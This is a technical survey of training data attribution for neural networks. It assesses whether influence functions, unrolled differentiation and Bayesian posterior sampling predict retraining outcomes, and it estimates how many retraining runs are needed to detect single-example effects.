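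Even with a fixed seed, training "without" an example can mean several things. Suppose a run uses the batches [A, C], [F, B] and [D, E], and we remove F. MAGIC gives F a data weight of zero, so the second batch contains only B and the others stay the same. Ordinary training code would fill the gap, giving [A, C], [B, D] and [E]. Shuffling the five remaining examples with the same random number generator could give a new order. Each choice defines a different counterfactual, and if training is sensitive to small changes, the results may differ as much as those from two different seeds.

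Leaving the gap is a reasonable convention because it changes only F's own contribution. But the retraining tests also leave the gap. Chen and colleagues, for instance, set the data weights of removed examples to zero and hold all other randomness fixed, so their high LDS values do not show that MAGIC predicts what happens when the batches are refilled. Averaging over seeds largely avoids the problem, since every order of the data is then equally likely.

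Even when the training run is fixed, an example's influence on the model still has to be defined, and there are other ways to define it. Deng and colleagues measure the effect of removing an example from one update, even if it appears again later. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* instead divides the loss reduction at each update among the examples and adds up each example's shares, so the scores sum to the total loss reduction.

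### When derivatives mislead

A derivative describes an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but removal is a full change from 1 to 0. Suppose the loss depends on the weight w of one example as

$$f(w, \xi) = 0.5 - 0.01w + 0.001\sin(1000w + \xi)$$

Removing the example raises the loss by 0.009 to 0.011, whatever the seed. But the rapid ripple makes the slope at w = 1 very steep, so even the exact derivative is useless for predicting this change. Its predictions range from −0.99 to +1.01, depending on the seed.

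Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They therefore measure smoothness by training with three slightly different, equally spaced settings and checking whether the slope between the first two matches the slope between the last two. Changing the training routine can often make it smoother. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom did this by adding a small constant inside a square root in the optimiser.

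Accurate scores are harder to compute for long training runs. Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 86 million weights from scratch for 30,518 steps, compared with about 600 in Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over the whole run, even 0.4% growth per step multiplies the derivative by about 10⁵³, far beyond the largest number single precision can represent (about 3 × 10³⁸), and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size made the scores finite but not accurate, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from only 12 subsets, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Stronger damping in the optimiser stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

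MAGIC did work over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues resumed training a model with 152 million weights from saved checkpoints and attributed only the next 100 steps, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In one series with the smaller model, the LDS fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Attribution over short windows is therefore reliable in some settings, but it leaves out everything the model learned before the checkpoint.

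The start of training may be the least smooth part. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly. This fits with Ilyas and Engstrom's workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. Doing so often makes the rest of training smooth, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data in those first steps. If a model has already been trained in a non-smooth way, changing the optimiser doesn't solve the problem either, because the scores would then explain a different model.

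### Averaging single-model scores

Both views can use the same methods because, as Ilyas and Engstrom observe, accurate single-model predictions average to the expected effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues already pool derivatives from separate runs. Someone who has computed scores for several seeds can therefore report both the effect in the deployed model and the average across seeds.

The number of seeds needed may be large, though. Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.00 to 0.08 between the block rankings from different seeds. Even at 0.08, two separate averages would need about 100 runs each to correlate at 0.9, by the same rough calculation as for K and Søgaard's results. Each backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training, so one such average would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs for a single query.

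Averaging derivatives over seeds is also impractical when training runs are unstable. In the ripple example, the average derivative over all seeds is 0.01, which is the right answer, but estimating it with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 500,000 seeds. Retraining once with and once without the training example, using the same seed, comes within 0.001 of the right answer.

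## Do influence functions and posteriors predict what retraining produces?

Averaging over many seeds usually takes too much computation, so practical methods replace retraining with an influence function or with samples from a posterior. These substitutes are useful only if they predict what retraining would produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions with two theorems, one about unrolled differentiation and one about Boltzmann distributions.

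### From unrolled differentiation to influence functions

In unrolled differentiation, one SGD step changes the response r (the predicted shift in the weights from removing z_m) as follows, averaged over the random choice of batch:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta_t\Big(H(\theta_t)\, r_t - \tfrac{1}{N}\nabla L(z_m, \theta_t)\Big)$$

Once the weights settle at a minimum θ*, the response r stops changing when Hr = ∇L/N. If H is invertible, then r = H⁻¹∇L/N, which is the influence function's prediction.

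Neural networks also have flat directions, in which H has zero curvature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if SGD converges to local minima, then under the assumptions below the response approaches

$$\frac{1}{N}H^{+}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) + r_{\text{flat}}$$

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, which inverts the nonzero curvatures and ignores the flat directions. The remainder r_flat lies entirely in the flat directions. It depends on the history of the training run and may not converge, but it is always zero in linear and logistic regression. If the weights converge to a saddle point instead of a minimum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge.

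| Assumption | Doubts about real networks |
|---|---|
| The curvature and the example's gradient are bounded and vary smoothly with the weights | Some losses curve ever more steeply far from the minimum |
| The learning rate decays towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum is infinite (1/t, for example) | Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps |
| The weights and the response stay bounded | In long runs, Lee and colleagues saw derivatives overflow |
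| At a minimum, the example's gradient has no component in a flat direction | This holds if moving in that direction leaves the example's loss unchanged, but not in general |
| Nonzero curvatures stay above some positive level | Curvatures can be tiny without being zero |
| Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges quickly and uniformly | This is hard to check for a large network |

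The theorem also covers only plain SGD with independently drawn batches, while most large models train with AdamW on shuffled data.

Training to convergence is probably the most doubtful requirement. In a direction with curvature h, the response reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−hs) of its final value, where s is the sum of the learning rates so far. The main UCI Concrete experiment used 580 steps, a learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9, which makes s about 165, allowing for momentum and warm-up. By then the response has converged in a direction with curvature 0.1, but it has reached only 15% of its final value in a direction with curvature 0.001, where the influence function would overstate it more than sixfold.

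Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on UCI Concrete by comparing the changes that unrolled differentiation and influence functions predict. The correlation between the two rose to about 90% during training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The measurement's gradient had almost no component in the flat directions, so ignoring r_flat made little difference. This is good evidence that the two methods can agree on a small regression problem.

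But two formulas can agree and both fail to predict retraining. Take a linear model with prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained with squared loss on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. Training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where both examples have zero loss and zero gradient, so the influence function predicts that removing the first example has no effect. Unrolled differentiation gives the same answer after long training, because giving the example slightly less weight only slows convergence to the same solution. But if we remove the example and retrain, w₁ gets no gradient and stays at its random starting value. If that value comes from a standard normal distribution, the average prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0 and its variance rises from 0 to 1.

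With weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the predicted change stays close to zero. Most classifiers never reach a gradient of exactly zero, but the example shows why influence functions can underestimate the effect of training examples that the model fits well.

### Shifting a Boltzmann distribution

The other theorem replaces the training run with a probability distribution over weights. Let J be the average training loss, β the inverse temperature and ε the amount by which we reduce the weight of z_m. The Boltzmann distribution is

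$$p_\varepsilon(\theta) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,[J(\theta) - \varepsilon L(z_m, \theta)]\big)$$

Setting ε = 1/N removes the example. With β = N and a flat prior, the distribution is the Bayesian posterior. As β grows and the temperature falls, the distribution concentrates on the global minima of the loss.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask which small shift, θ → θ + εr(θ), best turns the distribution with the example into the one without it. They measure the mismatch by the KL divergence divided by β, in the limit of large β. For small ε, the part that depends on r is ε² times the average, over the global minima, of

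$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r - \nabla L(z_m, \theta)^{\top} r$$

The minimum is at r = H⁺∇L, the influence function. Any smooth shift that differs from it on the minima does no better once ε is small enough.

The proof assumes that the loss attains its minimum, that the first three derivatives of each example's loss are bounded, and that the nonzero curvatures at the global minima are bounded away from zero. It also assumes an integrability condition, which ensures that the total probability is finite. This condition can fail in networks with ReLU units, where multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The set of minima then extends to infinity, so the distribution may not exist without weight decay.

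The theorem also assumes that the loss on z_m is the same at all the global minima, which is doubtful unless the network fits every example perfectly. Suppose two solutions, U and V, have the same total loss, but the loss on z_m is 0.5 higher under V. With β = N, removing z_m changes their probabilities from 50% each to 38% for U and 62% for V. If a measurement is 2 under U and 3 under V, its average rises from 2.5 to 2.62. A small shift in the weights cannot reproduce this change, because it moves no models from U to V. The problem is worse at lower temperatures. With β = 10N, removing z_m raises the probability of V from 50% to over 99%.

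Dividing by β also makes the criterion insensitive to the width of the distribution around each minimum. If the location stays the same but the curvature doubles, the KL divergence is about 0.15 at every temperature, so dividing it by β gives a value that approaches zero as β grows. The theorem therefore supports using influence functions to predict where solutions move, but not to predict every change in spread. This fits the earlier finding that only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance.

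It is also unclear whether trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify this assumption by the similarity of SGD to SGLD, which converges to this distribution. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would hold if the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and did not change during training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves randomly around an optimum and can be tuned to approximate a posterior there. The theorem about unrolled differentiation instead requires the learning rate to decay, so the two theorems support influence functions under different idealisations of training.

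### Do seeds sample from the posterior?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two distributions directly. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a two-class task, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They then counted how often training found each function, treating two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a test set.

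A function's posterior probability is how often it would appear if they drew random weights and kept only the networks that fit the training data. Doing this is impractical, so they estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, which is accurate for very wide networks. Functions that training frequently found tended to have a high posterior probability. This held for several architectures and optimisers, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews.

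This is the best evidence here that retraining resembles Bayesian sampling, at least in broad terms. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size and optimiser. They cite work by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences when sampling from the posterior of finite-width networks.

Attribution needs more than rough agreement between the posterior and the distribution of trained networks. If 80% of posterior samples and 78% of trained networks label a query correctly, the gap of two percentage points is small, but it is larger than most single-example effects. Agreement on one dataset also doesn't guarantee that both distributions change in the same way when we remove an example.

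Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separate uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to random seeds. They randomly reweight the training examples to make several versions of a dataset and train models with several seeds on each. Differences between the versions' average predictions reflect the limited data, and differences between seeds within a version reflect training randomness. Suppose models with two different seeds predict a class with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 when trained on one version, and 0.7 and 0.3 when trained on another. The data then contribute about 0.02 nats of uncertainty, measured by entropy, and the seeds about 0.09.

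In Jain and Bates's experiments, the seeds generally contributed more to the total than the data did. An ordinary ensemble, trained on the unchanged dataset with different seeds, captured the seeds' contribution. Jain and Bates also prove that the total approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows, which links ensembles to Bayesian uncertainty.

However, the proof assumes that there is a single correct set of weights and that training finds the best fit to the data. In that case every seed would give the same model. The result helps explain why ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates, but it does not show that seeds sample from the posterior.

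### Sampling around one model

Even if retraining followed the posterior, a sampler would still have to represent it accurately. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, argue that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD probably do not apply to neural networks. Many of these guarantees require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly as the weights move away from a minimum. The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so even a two-layer network breaks this condition.

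SGLD can overshoot. For a single weight w with loss w⁴ and a step size of 0.01, the gradient part of each step subtracts 0.02w³. Starting from w = 11, the next values are about −16 and 61, and the chain diverges. Chains that start at a trained model may never go that far out, but if they don't, the guarantee for the whole posterior is of little use.

Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore test whether samplers are accurate near a single minimum. They use the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of weights with nearly minimal loss shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller. With n training examples and average training loss J, the estimate is

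$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[J(\theta)] - J(\theta^*)\big)$$

where the average is over the sampled weights. At an ordinary minimum, λ is half the number of weights, and flat directions lower it. Its exact value is known for deep linear networks. Of five samplers, the most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight (RMSProp preconditioning), in tests on networks with up to about 100 million weights.

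A sampler can estimate λ correctly and still get influence scores wrong. At an ordinary minimum with two weights, each direction should contribute 0.5 to λ. If a sampler's variance were 40% too high in one direction and 40% too low in the other, the contributions would be 0.7 and 0.3. The total would still be correct, but the covariances along each direction would be off by 40%.

A related problem is that the chains used to estimate Bayesian influence functions may be too short to converge. In a flat direction, plain SGLD with step size η and localization strength γ takes about 2/(ηγ) steps to lose its dependence on its starting point. For its speed comparison on Pythia models, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* lists a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and γ = 300, which gives about 1,300 steps, but it ran each chain for only 500 steps and kept every draw. With plain SGLD,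 the pooled draws would have only about 30% of the intended variance in flat directions. Preconditioning changes this figure, but a chain that has not converged still samples a different distribution from the one used to define the Bayesian influence function.

Every draw from a local posterior stays near one trained model, so longer chains would not make the posterior cover the spread over seeds. Averaging the scores over several trained models would improve an estimate of the average local influence, but it would still leave out changes in how often training reaches each solution, as in the example with U and V.

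### Retraining tests of the Bayesian influence function

Kreer and colleagues expect their method to predict retraining if SGD approximates Bayesian inference. To test this, they trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and computed scores from a single trained model. They then retrained on 100 random subsets and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

The LDS of the Bayesian influence function was within the margin of error of EK-FAC's. EK-FAC was slightly ahead when the scored set was large, and the Bayesian method was ahead when it was small. Both methods outperformed gradient similarity and a single-model version of TRAK. Sampling is therefore a workable alternative to EK-FAC for this network, but three details limit what the test shows about retraining:

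- **Training length:** the scored model trained for eight epochs and the retrained models for only one. One of the smallest subsets had about 475 images. With a batch size of 1,024, a single epoch on it is at most one update. The lead on small datasets may therefore reflect very short training.
- **The score:** the usual LDS takes one query and correlates predictions with outcomes across subsets. The published formula here takes one subset and correlates across queries. If the experiments followed that formula, a method could score well by recognising which test images are difficult, without identifying the training images that matter.
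- **Seeds:** the LDS varied substantially between the five repetitions, while the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and gradient similarity gave consistent results within each one. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

The Bayesian method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, again training 100 models:

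| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The figure of 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it.

The settings partly support this explanation. With γ = 50,000 and βN = 800, the equivalent damping is 62.5. Damping that strong would usually make the leading term close to gradient similarity, which scored 0.198, so much of the difference may come from the sampler. If noise were the only cause, its variance would be about 2.2 times that of the signal under the rule from Vary and colleagues. The restriction to attention weights may also have contributed. In either case, a better sampler might only raise the score to that of gradient similarity,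 which needs no sampling.

### Removing a known property from the training data

Another way to test influence functions is to remove text with a known property from the training data and check whether the functions identify it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether the removed text was among the most influential training sentences for queries that only the full model got right.

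Filtering had a clear effect on grammar. The largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%. For the largest models, the table gives the highest share of top-ten sentences that contained the removed property. The ranking used the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct and incorrect versions of the query.

| Removed property | Share of top ten |
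|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers such as "few" | 86% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?", and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But a simple word-matching search found sentences with reflexives every time.

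These results show that influence functions can find relevant text in pretraining data. They provide less evidence that influence functions can predict the effects of removing that text, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the text with a property and did not retrain without the highest-scoring sentences. Luo and colleagues cite several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting language-model data.

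Training randomness may also have affected the choice of queries about facts. In the model trained on general text, filtering reduced accuracy on 601 facts by 3.7 percentage points, a net loss of about 22 facts. But the full model knew 52 facts that the filtered model did not. If both figures use the same criterion, the filtered model must have known roughly 30 facts that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, but they trained with only one seed, and a change in the order of the data could have the same effect. Training a second model on all the text with a different seed would show how many facts change without any filtering.

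### Testing the mean and the spread

None of these experiments compares a posterior's predictions with the full distribution of retrained models. One could do this on a small image classifier by training many seeds on the full dataset and many more without each of 20 small groups of examples. If 𝓖 is a removed group, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta \mid D \setminus \mathcal{G})\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} L(z_i, \theta)\Big)$$

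If models trained with different seeds were samples from the posterior, we would not need a Langevin sampler. We could weight each model trained without the group by the exponential factor to predict the distribution of measurements after training on all the data. For example, two models with losses of 0.1 and 0.6 on the group would get 62% and 38% of the total weight. We could then compare the predicted mean and variance with those of the models actually trained on the full dataset.

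The groups must be small enough that a few models do not receive nearly all the weight. If a group's total loss is normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 1, 1,600 weighted models give about as much information as 590 unweighted ones.

Detecting a 10% change in variance takes about 1,600 runs per group of models, by the earlier estimate, so the full dataset and the 20 reduced ones would need 33,600 runs in total. The weighted predictions would be somewhat noisier. Ilyas and colleagues needed 17 seconds per run for their CIFAR-10 networks, and at that speed the runs would take about 160 hours of GPU time. The same models could also test influence functions and local posteriors, if the researchers fixed β, γ and the damping before seeing the results.

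If the weighted models failed to predict the full-data distribution, retraining would not follow the posterior, and a better sampler would not fix this. If the weighted models succeeded but local posteriors failed, the cause would be the sampler or staying close to one model. Local posteriors might also predict the mean correctly but not the variance, in which case they could estimate average influence but could not find examples that make training less predictable.

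## Can the effect of a single example be detected?

Researchers can test predictions about groups of examples with a few thousand training runs, but attribution methods usually score each example separately. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so even a correct prediction will look wrong unless one trains a great many models. Retraining experiments have often failed to confirm the scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", whereas some researchers had concluded that influence functions cannot predict leave-one-out retraining.

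### Matching the leave-one-out distribution

In one experiment, researchers removed training examples from UCI Concrete one at a time, retrained a small network with many seeds, and compared its output on a fixed query with the output predicted by unrolled differentiation. In single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero, because changing the seed affected the output far more than changing which example was removed. When the outputs were averaged over seeds, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 90% with hundreds of them. The retrained models used different seeds from the models trained on all the data, so the agreement did not depend on matching runs.

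A rough calculation shows how small the effects were. Let v be the variance over seeds divided by the variance of the true average effects across examples. If the predictions are perfect, their correlation with effects averaged over R retrained models is 1/√(1 + v/R). A correlation of 0.9 at R = 300 implies that v is about 70. The standard deviation of the true effects across examples is therefore about 0.12 times the standard deviation over seeds, and the correlation with a single run would be only 0.12.

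This experiment is good evidence that gradient-based predictions can sometimes match leave-one-out retraining, but it covers a favourable case. The dataset has only about a thousand examples, and each example usually matters less in a larger dataset. The network is also small enough for exact unrolled differentiation, and the 90% figure is for means rather than whole distributions.

### How many runs one effect needs

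Suppose that removing an example shifts the mean measurement by d, and that the measurement has a standard deviation of s over seeds, with or without the example. With n independent runs in each group, the difference between the group means has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true shift must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

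$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

| Shift in the mean | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5s | 63 |
| 0.1s | 1,570 |
| 0.05s | 6,280 |
| 0.01s | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs. When the measurements are normally distributed, the ratio d/s is the quantity μ that *f-INE* uses to measure influence, so the requirement can also be written as 15.7/μ².

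Someone who already has a very large number of runs on the full dataset needs only about half as many runs without the example as they otherwise would. Testing 50,000 examples with at most a 5% chance of any false positive would take about four times as many runs per example as testing just one.

Using the same seeds in both groups can help. If r is the correlation between the outputs of matched runs, the required number of pairs is

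$$n \approx 15.7\,(1 - r)\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

With r = 0.99, detecting a shift of 0.01s takes 1,570 pairs instead of 157,000. With r = 0, matching the seeds doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed. In the invented example with five seeds, r is about −0.06, because removing the training example raised the loss for some seeds and lowered it for others.

The correlation is likely to be high in a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate, where the two models stay close together. It may be close to zero in a long training run from random weights, because of the early divergence that Kwok and colleagues found. It may also be close to zero if later examples fill the gap that the removed one leaves in its batch.

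### Direct tests with matched seeds

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces an influence method that stores training gradients in compressed form. To test it on single examples, Li and colleagues took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and 50 more times, each time leaving out a different one of the 50, which came to 2,550 runs. To keep runs with the same seed matched, they used the same starting weights and batches, except that the batch with the removed sequence shrank from eight examples to seven. They also switched off dropout and used deterministic algorithms.

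Across 487 queries, the mean rank correlation between the effects and the attribution scores, both averaged over seeds, was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. If scores and effects were unrelated, the rank correlation for one query, computed from 50 pairs, would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Even if averaging over queries did nothing to reduce this noise, 0.40 would be nearly three standard deviations above zero. The scores therefore probably contain information about the effects of randomly chosen examples.

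The quality of the scores is harder to judge. The measured effects are still noisy after 50 seeds, so even a perfect method would score below 1. Li and colleagues do not estimate what it would score, although they could do so from how much each effect varies between seeds. Their confidence intervals of about ±0.012 account for the choice of queries but not for the choice of the 50 sequences or the seeds.

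*RL-IF* (2026) reports a direct test in reinforcement learning, on a small grid game called FrozenLake. It used 256 retraining runs and let the learner collect new data after each deletion. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.69 (standard error 0.04) for a method that accounts for this change in the data, and 0.54 (standard error 0.17) for TracIn, so the difference between the methods is uncertain. Like the other direct tests, this one used a setting small enough for repeated retraining.

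### How retraining noise lowers the LDS

To judge single-example effects in larger datasets, we need to know how the noise from seeds compares with the effect of changing the data. Vary and colleagues measured this by retraining models on random halves of three datasets, with 20 or 40 seeds per half. Their noise-to-signal ratio, written λ here, is the variance of a measurement over seeds divided by the variance, across the random halves, of its average over seeds.

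The ratio determines the best correlation that any attribution method can reach. The formula has the same form as the earlier rule for ensembles, with retraining noise in place of attribution noise. If ρ is the correlation with the true averages, the expected correlation with averages measured over R runs per subset is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The table gives the median ratio over queries and the resulting ceiling for a perfect method.

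| Dataset and model | λ | Ceiling, 1 run per subset | Ceiling, 2 runs | Ceiling, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, BERT fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

With five seeds on CIFAR-10, a perfect method would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.77 and a rank correlation of about 0.75. A method that scored 0.45 would have a true correlation of about 0.58. Adding more subsets does not remove this bias. The fine-tuned models are much less noisy, probably in part because every run starts from the same pretrained weights.

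Vary and colleagues correct for the noise using at least two runs per subset. They calculate the variance between runs on the same subset, average it over subsets, divide by R, the number of runs per subset, and subtract the result from the variance of the subset averages. Suppose there are two runs per subset, the average variance between runs is 3.4, and the subset averages have a variance of 2.7. Noise accounts for 3.4/2 = 1.7 of the 2.7, which leaves a signal variance of 1.0. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or about 0.49.

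Without the correction, an evaluator has to divide a fixed number of runs between more seeds, which reduce the bias, and more subsets, which reduce the sampling error. Even with the best division, the error is only guaranteed to fall with the inverse cube root of the total number of runs. With the correction, it falls with the inverse square root, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs instead of 1,000.

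They reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a separate bias that comes from using few subsets. With ten subsets and a true rank correlation of 0.5, the average estimate would be about 0.46. On CIFAR-10, this correction made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as those from 96. Needing fewer retrainings makes it easier to compare attribution methods, but it does not make the effect of any single example larger.

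### The size of a typical effect

Vary and colleagues do not estimate single-example effects, but a new calculation from their ratios gives a rough figure. Assume that each example adds a fixed amount a_i to the average measurement whenever it is in the training set. A random half includes each example with probability 1/2, so example i contributes a_i²/4 to the variance across subsets. With N examples, the total is N·a²/4, where a is the root mean square effect. By the definition of λ, this variance also equals s²/λ. Hence

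$$a = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N\lambda}}$$

Substituting this into the power formula gives a requirement of about 3.9 × N × λ runs in each group.

| Dataset | Training examples | λ | Typical effect | Runs in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | 0.005s | 670,000 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 0.19 | 0.021s | 37,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 0.39 | 0.047s | 7,100 |

Ilyas and colleagues needed 17 seconds per run for their CIFAR-10 networks. At that speed, the two groups for one image would take about 6,300 hours of GPU time. Repeating the UCI Concrete experiment on CIFAR-10 would be similarly difficult, because v would be about 43,000 instead of 70, and a perfect method would need around 180,000 seeds per removed image to reach a correlation of 0.9.

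These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Interactions between examples also add to the variance across subsets, so the separate effects may be smaller than the formula implies. Effects are probably even smaller in the full dataset, because an image has more near-duplicates there than in a random half, but training on more data may also reduce the noise. The calculation leaves out any effect that all examples share, because every subset has the same size. For WikiText-2, the researchers used the same seeds for every subset and removed the shift common to all subsets, so s is less than the full variation between seeds.

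Training a pool of models on random halves of the training set could test every image at once. But even with 300,000 runs, the number Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, each estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.004s, almost as large as the typical effect.

### Rare examples with large effects

The root mean square describes a typical example, but a few examples can have much larger effects. Under the same assumptions, the squared effects of all the examples on a query add up to 4s²/λ, or about 1.17s² for CIFAR-10. If ten images accounted for half of this total in equal shares, each would have an effect of about 0.24s, which one could detect with roughly 270 runs in each group.

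The total also limits how many images can have large effects. For a query with the median noise ratio, at most 116 of the 50,000 images can have an effect of 0.1s or more, and at most four can reach 0.5s. Attribution to single examples can therefore be reliable for a few strong influences but untestable for almost all the others.

The strongly linked pairs of images that Feldman and Zhang found are consistent with this. A yes-or-no measurement has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so their threshold of 0.15 is at least 0.3 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that large would take no more than about 175 runs in each group. But these pairs made up only about 0.02% of the pairs they searched.

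An example's effect on itself is often large too. Meeus and colleagues divided their 1,000 language models into separate pools of different sizes and used each pool to estimate every record's influence on itself. The estimates varied very little between pools of 500 models. Such tests show that retraining can reliably measure memorisation, but they don't show that it can measure the much weaker effects of most examples on other queries.

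### Defining, estimating and verifying an effect

The expected leave-one-out effect is well defined whether it is 0.5s or 0.00005s, even if nobody can measure it. Verifying an estimate of the effect can take far more computation than producing the estimate.

Influence functions and unrolled differentiation can produce precise estimates because they predict the shift for each model directly. Suppose the predicted shifts for ten trained models average 0.005s, with a standard deviation of 0.002s. The standard error of that average is about 0.0006s. Confirming a shift of 0.005s by retraining would take about 630,000 runs in each group. If each run took an hour, the two groups would need more than 140 years of computing.

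A prediction can be consistent across seeds and still be wrong. In the linear model discussed earlier, both methods missed a large change in the average prediction. The error was the same for every seed, so averaging the scores over more seeds would not have exposed it.

The single-run method in *f-INE* has a similar limitation. In an experiment on MNIST, swapping the positions of two training images greatly changed the scores that older methods gave to one of them, while *f-INE* selected more consistent sets of influential examples across shuffles. That consistency does not show that retraining would produce the predicted change. The theory behind the method also gives only an upper bound on influence over the whole run, which can rule out a large effect if the bound is small but cannot confirm one. If a training example has a normalised influence of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, its total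 influence is at most 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03.

For most examples, the evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers can check a method on strong influences and on groups, then assume that it works about as well for weak single examples. This assumption is reasonable if the same approximation applies in both cases, but it could fail because strong influences often involve memorised examples, which the model may process differently from the rest.

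### What a high LDS implies for single examples

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* recommends the LDS as a practical substitute for thousands of leave-one-out retrainings. The substitution is clearly justified if effects add up. Let a_i be the true effect of example i and b_i its attribution score. Over random subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between the summed effects and the summed scores equals the correlation between a_i and b_i across examples. A noise-free LDS, measured with Pearson correlation, would then equal this single-example correlation.

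Even so, a good LDS leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports an LDS of about 0.5. If the effects and scores were normally distributed around zero, the scores would have the right sign for 67% of examples at that LDS, compared with 50% for guessing. The LDS of 0.6 for ensembles would raise this to 70%.

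A few large effects can also dominate the correlation. In the earlier case, ten images account for half of the total squared effect. A method that scored those ten perfectly and gave every other image a score of zero would have a correlation of about 0.71. It would be useful for finding strong influences, but it would provide no information for ranking the other 49,990 images.

Real effects do not simply add up, and the two tests can give very different results. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) reports both for several methods, including its own, Diff-In, which uses checkpoints from training. These are the results for models trained with SGD:

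| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.328 | 0.009 |
| EK-FAC | 0.354 | 0.042 |
| SGD-Influence | 0.665 | 0.241 |
| Diff-In | 0.752 | 0.271 |

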